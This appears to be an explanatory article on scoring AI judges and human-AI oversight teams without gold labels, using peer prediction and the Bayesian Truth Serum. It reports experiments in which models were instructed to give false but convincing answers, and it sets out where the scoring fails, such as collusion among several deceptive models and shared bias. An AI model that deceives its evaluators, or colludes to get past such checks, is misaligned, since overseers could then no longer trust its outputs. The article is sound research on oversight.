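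Those 50 labels settle which of the two explanations is right, but they don't measure accuracy precisely. If the experts find seven errors, the estimated accuracy of each judge is about 80%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The estimate also assumes that the majority is usually right in the split cases, and the experts would have to label some of those to check.

According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd later found that gold labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using small labelled sets to decide how much dependence to include in the model. An organisation can fit several models before and after adding the labels. If the models still give different results on whether the team beats the AI, the organisation needs more labels.

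Experts should use some of these labels on cases where the team and its AI disagree. In the example with the similar outside judge, experts who examined the 69 disagreements decided in the AI's favor would find that the team was right in 42 of them. With only 100 disagreements in total, the experts could label all of them and drop the AI judge.

With 10,000 disagreements, experts could label only a sample and use it to correct the AI judge's verdicts on the rest. The similar judge would save them little work. Each expert label would be worth at most about 1.1 labels without a judge, compared with about 1.5 for the independent judge.

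## Can judges be scored by how well they predict one another?

Peer prediction scores a judge by how much its answers help predict other judges' answers, so it needs no gold labels. It was designed to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could check. Using the scores to find out which judges are more accurate requires additional assumptions.

### Paying for honest reports

The simplest scheme would pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are good. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a good product and a 45% chance with a bad one. After a bad experience, a buyer should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. A buyer paid for matching the next buyer's report would therefore expect to earn more by falsely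 reporting a good experience.

Miller and colleagues instead pay each buyer according to how well their report predicts the next buyer's. The organiser, who knows these percentages, turns each report into a forecast. The chance that the next report is good is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reported. A buyer who had a bad experience can expect −0.69 for admitting it and −0.75 for lying, because the lie makes the forecast too confident. The organiser can add a constant to the scores so that nobody loses money.

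Honesty earns the best score here only if the other buyers are honest too. If everyone always reports a good experience, each buyer scores −0.34, which is higher than the honest buyers' average of −0.63. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) points out this weakness and cites an online experiment in which people coordinated on the reports that paid most.

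The organiser also has to know in advance how buyers' experiences relate to one another. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

points for an answer = log(share who gave it / share people predicted)

Suppose people predict that 20% of raters will call a chatbot's reply rude, and 30% do. Using logarithms to base 2, a rater who answers "rude" earns 0.58 points and one who answers "not rude" loses 0.19, even though most raters chose "not rude". The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who finds the reply rude will usually expect more people to agree than someone who doesn't, and will therefore expect the average prediction to be too low. A second score rewards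 accurate predictions.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up items, and paying people by their scores made them more honest.

### From honest answers to correct ones

An honest rater can still be wrong. A later study in *Nature*, described in Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, used the same two questions to suggest which answer is true. Suppose 60% of raters pass a convincing false claim and 40% flag it. Those who flag it realise it will fool others, so they predict 35% flags, while the rest predict 15%. The average prediction is 23%. At 40%, flags are more common than predicted, so the method picks the minority's answer, that the claim is false. It works when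 the people who know the answer also know what mistakes others will make.

Scoring AI judges by how well they predict one another has not made their collective answers more accurate so far. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four language models judged 871 code review items, and every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test on 150 exam and general knowledge questions showed the same pattern. The method did produce better-calibrated probabilities, so it may be more useful for estimating confidence than for choosing answers.

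Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether peer prediction payments measure the quality of each person's reports. A scheme can encourage honesty on average and still measure individuals badly, much as a student who deserves a B would be graded badly by a lottery with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F. They simulated students grading one another's work, then used real grading data from four semesters. Most existing schemes measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the schemes that measured it best were easy to exploit. Adding a statistical model of graders' errors made some schemes both better at measuring quality and harder to exploit.

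Students typically grade only three to six pieces of work per assignment, so chance has a large effect on their scores. Chance would matter less for an organisation with thousands of verdicts from each judge, but more verdicts would not remove a bias.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a scheme by Schoenebeck and Yu to language models. The source is the judge who receives the score. The target is another judge who has answered the same question. The expert is a model that predicts the target's answer, and it doesn't have to be good at the task itself. Scoring takes three steps:

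1. The expert reads some earlier questions with the target's answers, then a new question. The researchers calculate the probability it gives to the target's actual answer.
2. They repeat this, but now the expert also sees the source's answers, including the one to the new question.
3. The source's score is the improvement in the prediction:

score = log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

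Each participant takes a turn as the source for every other participant, and the researchers average the results.

Suppose yes and no answers are equally common, and the expert has learned how often the source and target agree. Without the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 50%. If the source and target agree on 80% of cases, seeing the source's answer raises this to 80% when they agree and lowers it to 20% when they don't. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and a source that predicts the target perfectly earns 1 bit per case.

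| Source and target agree on | Score when they agree | Score when they disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | +0.68 | −1.32 | 0.28 bits |
| 60% of cases | +0.26 | −0.32 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% of cases | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 20% of cases | −1.32 | +0.68 | 0.28 bits |

A source that usually gives the opposite answer is as useful for prediction as one that usually gives the same answer, so a good judge and one who reverses every verdict get the same score.

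Two judges who flag outputs at random score zero on average, however often they agree by chance, because neither one's verdict helps to predict the other's.

In this yes-no example, a more accurate source gets a higher average score if the source and target err independently and both beat chance. But counting how often each source agrees with the target would give the same ranking. Peer prediction is more useful for written answers, where agreement is hard to count. Participants in Qiu and colleagues' experiments typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words.

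### What a weak expert can do

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They knew the correct answers but used them only to check the method.

In one experiment, the participants were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was a model with 7 billion. The larger models tended to earn higher scores. When the researchers averaged the results by model and subject, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.50. It was above 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

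Another experiment tested whether the scores could expose deception. Some copies of a model answered honestly, while others followed instructions to give false but convincing answers. An ordinary AI judge, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

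Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so an honest source improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one damages it. A strong expert needs less help, so the difference between the two sources' effects is smaller. The results don't consistently follow size, though. With 7-billion-parameter participants from the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 77% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%.

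The scores also worked as a training signal. After teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, the researchers trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Telling whether a single answer is correct was much harder. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

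| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction score | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong, so a bad choice of expert can reverse a ranking. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even when a score works well, but that doesn't explain the negative values. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. The method therefore still needs some gold labels, though they can come from a different task.

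### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They also proved that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher score on average. The proof relies on the fact that distorting an answer can't add information to it.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how everyone's answers relate. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. For example, suppose judges expect to agree on 80% of yes-no questions, and their beliefs about how likely others are to give an answer differ by up to a factor of two. To be 95% sure that a lie gains no more than half the honest score of 0.28 bits, the theorem's formula requires over 1,000 participants and as many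 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice. The main experiments used only a handful of participants, often with a single expert, and their results are evidence that the method can work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at that scale.

Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. Schoenebeck and Yu note that everyone would earn the same if they all swapped "yes" and "no". The theorems by Qiu and colleagues cover one participant lying alone and don't rule out collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. The method worked better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

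Even honest judges may be predicting a shared bias. The three judges described earlier responded to a chatbot's confident tone and were right on only 58% of its answers. If half the answers are correct, each of these judges earns 0.32 bits for predicting another. A perfect judge would agree with them on only 58% of answers and earn 0.02 bits, so peer prediction would rank the perfect judge last.

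This is a serious risk with AI judges. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten AI judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. Peer prediction is a different method from polling, but both depend on other models' answers reflecting the truth.

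### Scoring an oversight team

An organisation could use peer prediction to compare an oversight team with its members, but the targets must come from outside the team. Otherwise, the team could earn a high score by copying its AI. In the earlier example, the team usually copies its AI and is one point less accurate. If the human, the AI and the team serve as one another's targets, the team still scores higher, averaging 0.42 bits to the AI's 0.40. With an independent outside target that is right in 75% of cases, the AI correctly scores higher, with 0.066 bits to the team's 0.062.

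Copying can also affect the result through written explanations. A team that has read the AI's reasoning may repeat its phrases, which can raise a score because the expert predicts the target's exact words. The organisation could score only the verdicts, but for yes-no questions it could then simply count agreement with the outside judge.

The outside judges might also secretly consult the same AI. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a finding that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used language models for a summarising task. They propose collecting the AI's own answers and comparing people only across questions to which the AI gave the same answer. People gain points when they agree with another person on the same question, and lose points when their answer to one question matches the other person's answer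 to a different question.

Suppose the AI and two people are each right on 80% of balanced yes-no questions, and their errors are independent. When the AI says "yes", the two people give the same answer 68% of the time. One person's answer to one of these questions matches the other person's answer to a different one 56% of the time. Each person's score is the difference between these rates, about 0.12. Two people who copied the AI would match every time in both comparisons and score zero.

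Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding simulated copiers to two sets of human ratings. The method was good at detecting people who copied the AI or guessed on some questions. But it can fail if people form their own opinion first and then combine it with the AI's answer, which is how an oversight team is supposed to work. Ruling out this failure requires stronger assumptions, which usually did not hold in tests with real language models.

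The adjusted score also can't show whether a team beats its AI. It measures what someone adds to the AI's answers, so the AI itself scores zero. A person who is right on 70% of cases could outscore an AI that is right on 95%.

Zhang and colleagues studied people who may have used AI, but did not compare a team with its members. Qiu and colleagues experimented only with AI models. Researchers could test the method on teams by adding it to an experiment with hidden gold labels, such as the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, and checking whether it ranks the human, the AI and the team in the same order as the labels do. If it did, a ranking that puts the team first on a task without gold labels would be some evidence that the team is more accurate than its members. The ranking would not show how many more cases the team gets right, or whether it is accurate enough to use.
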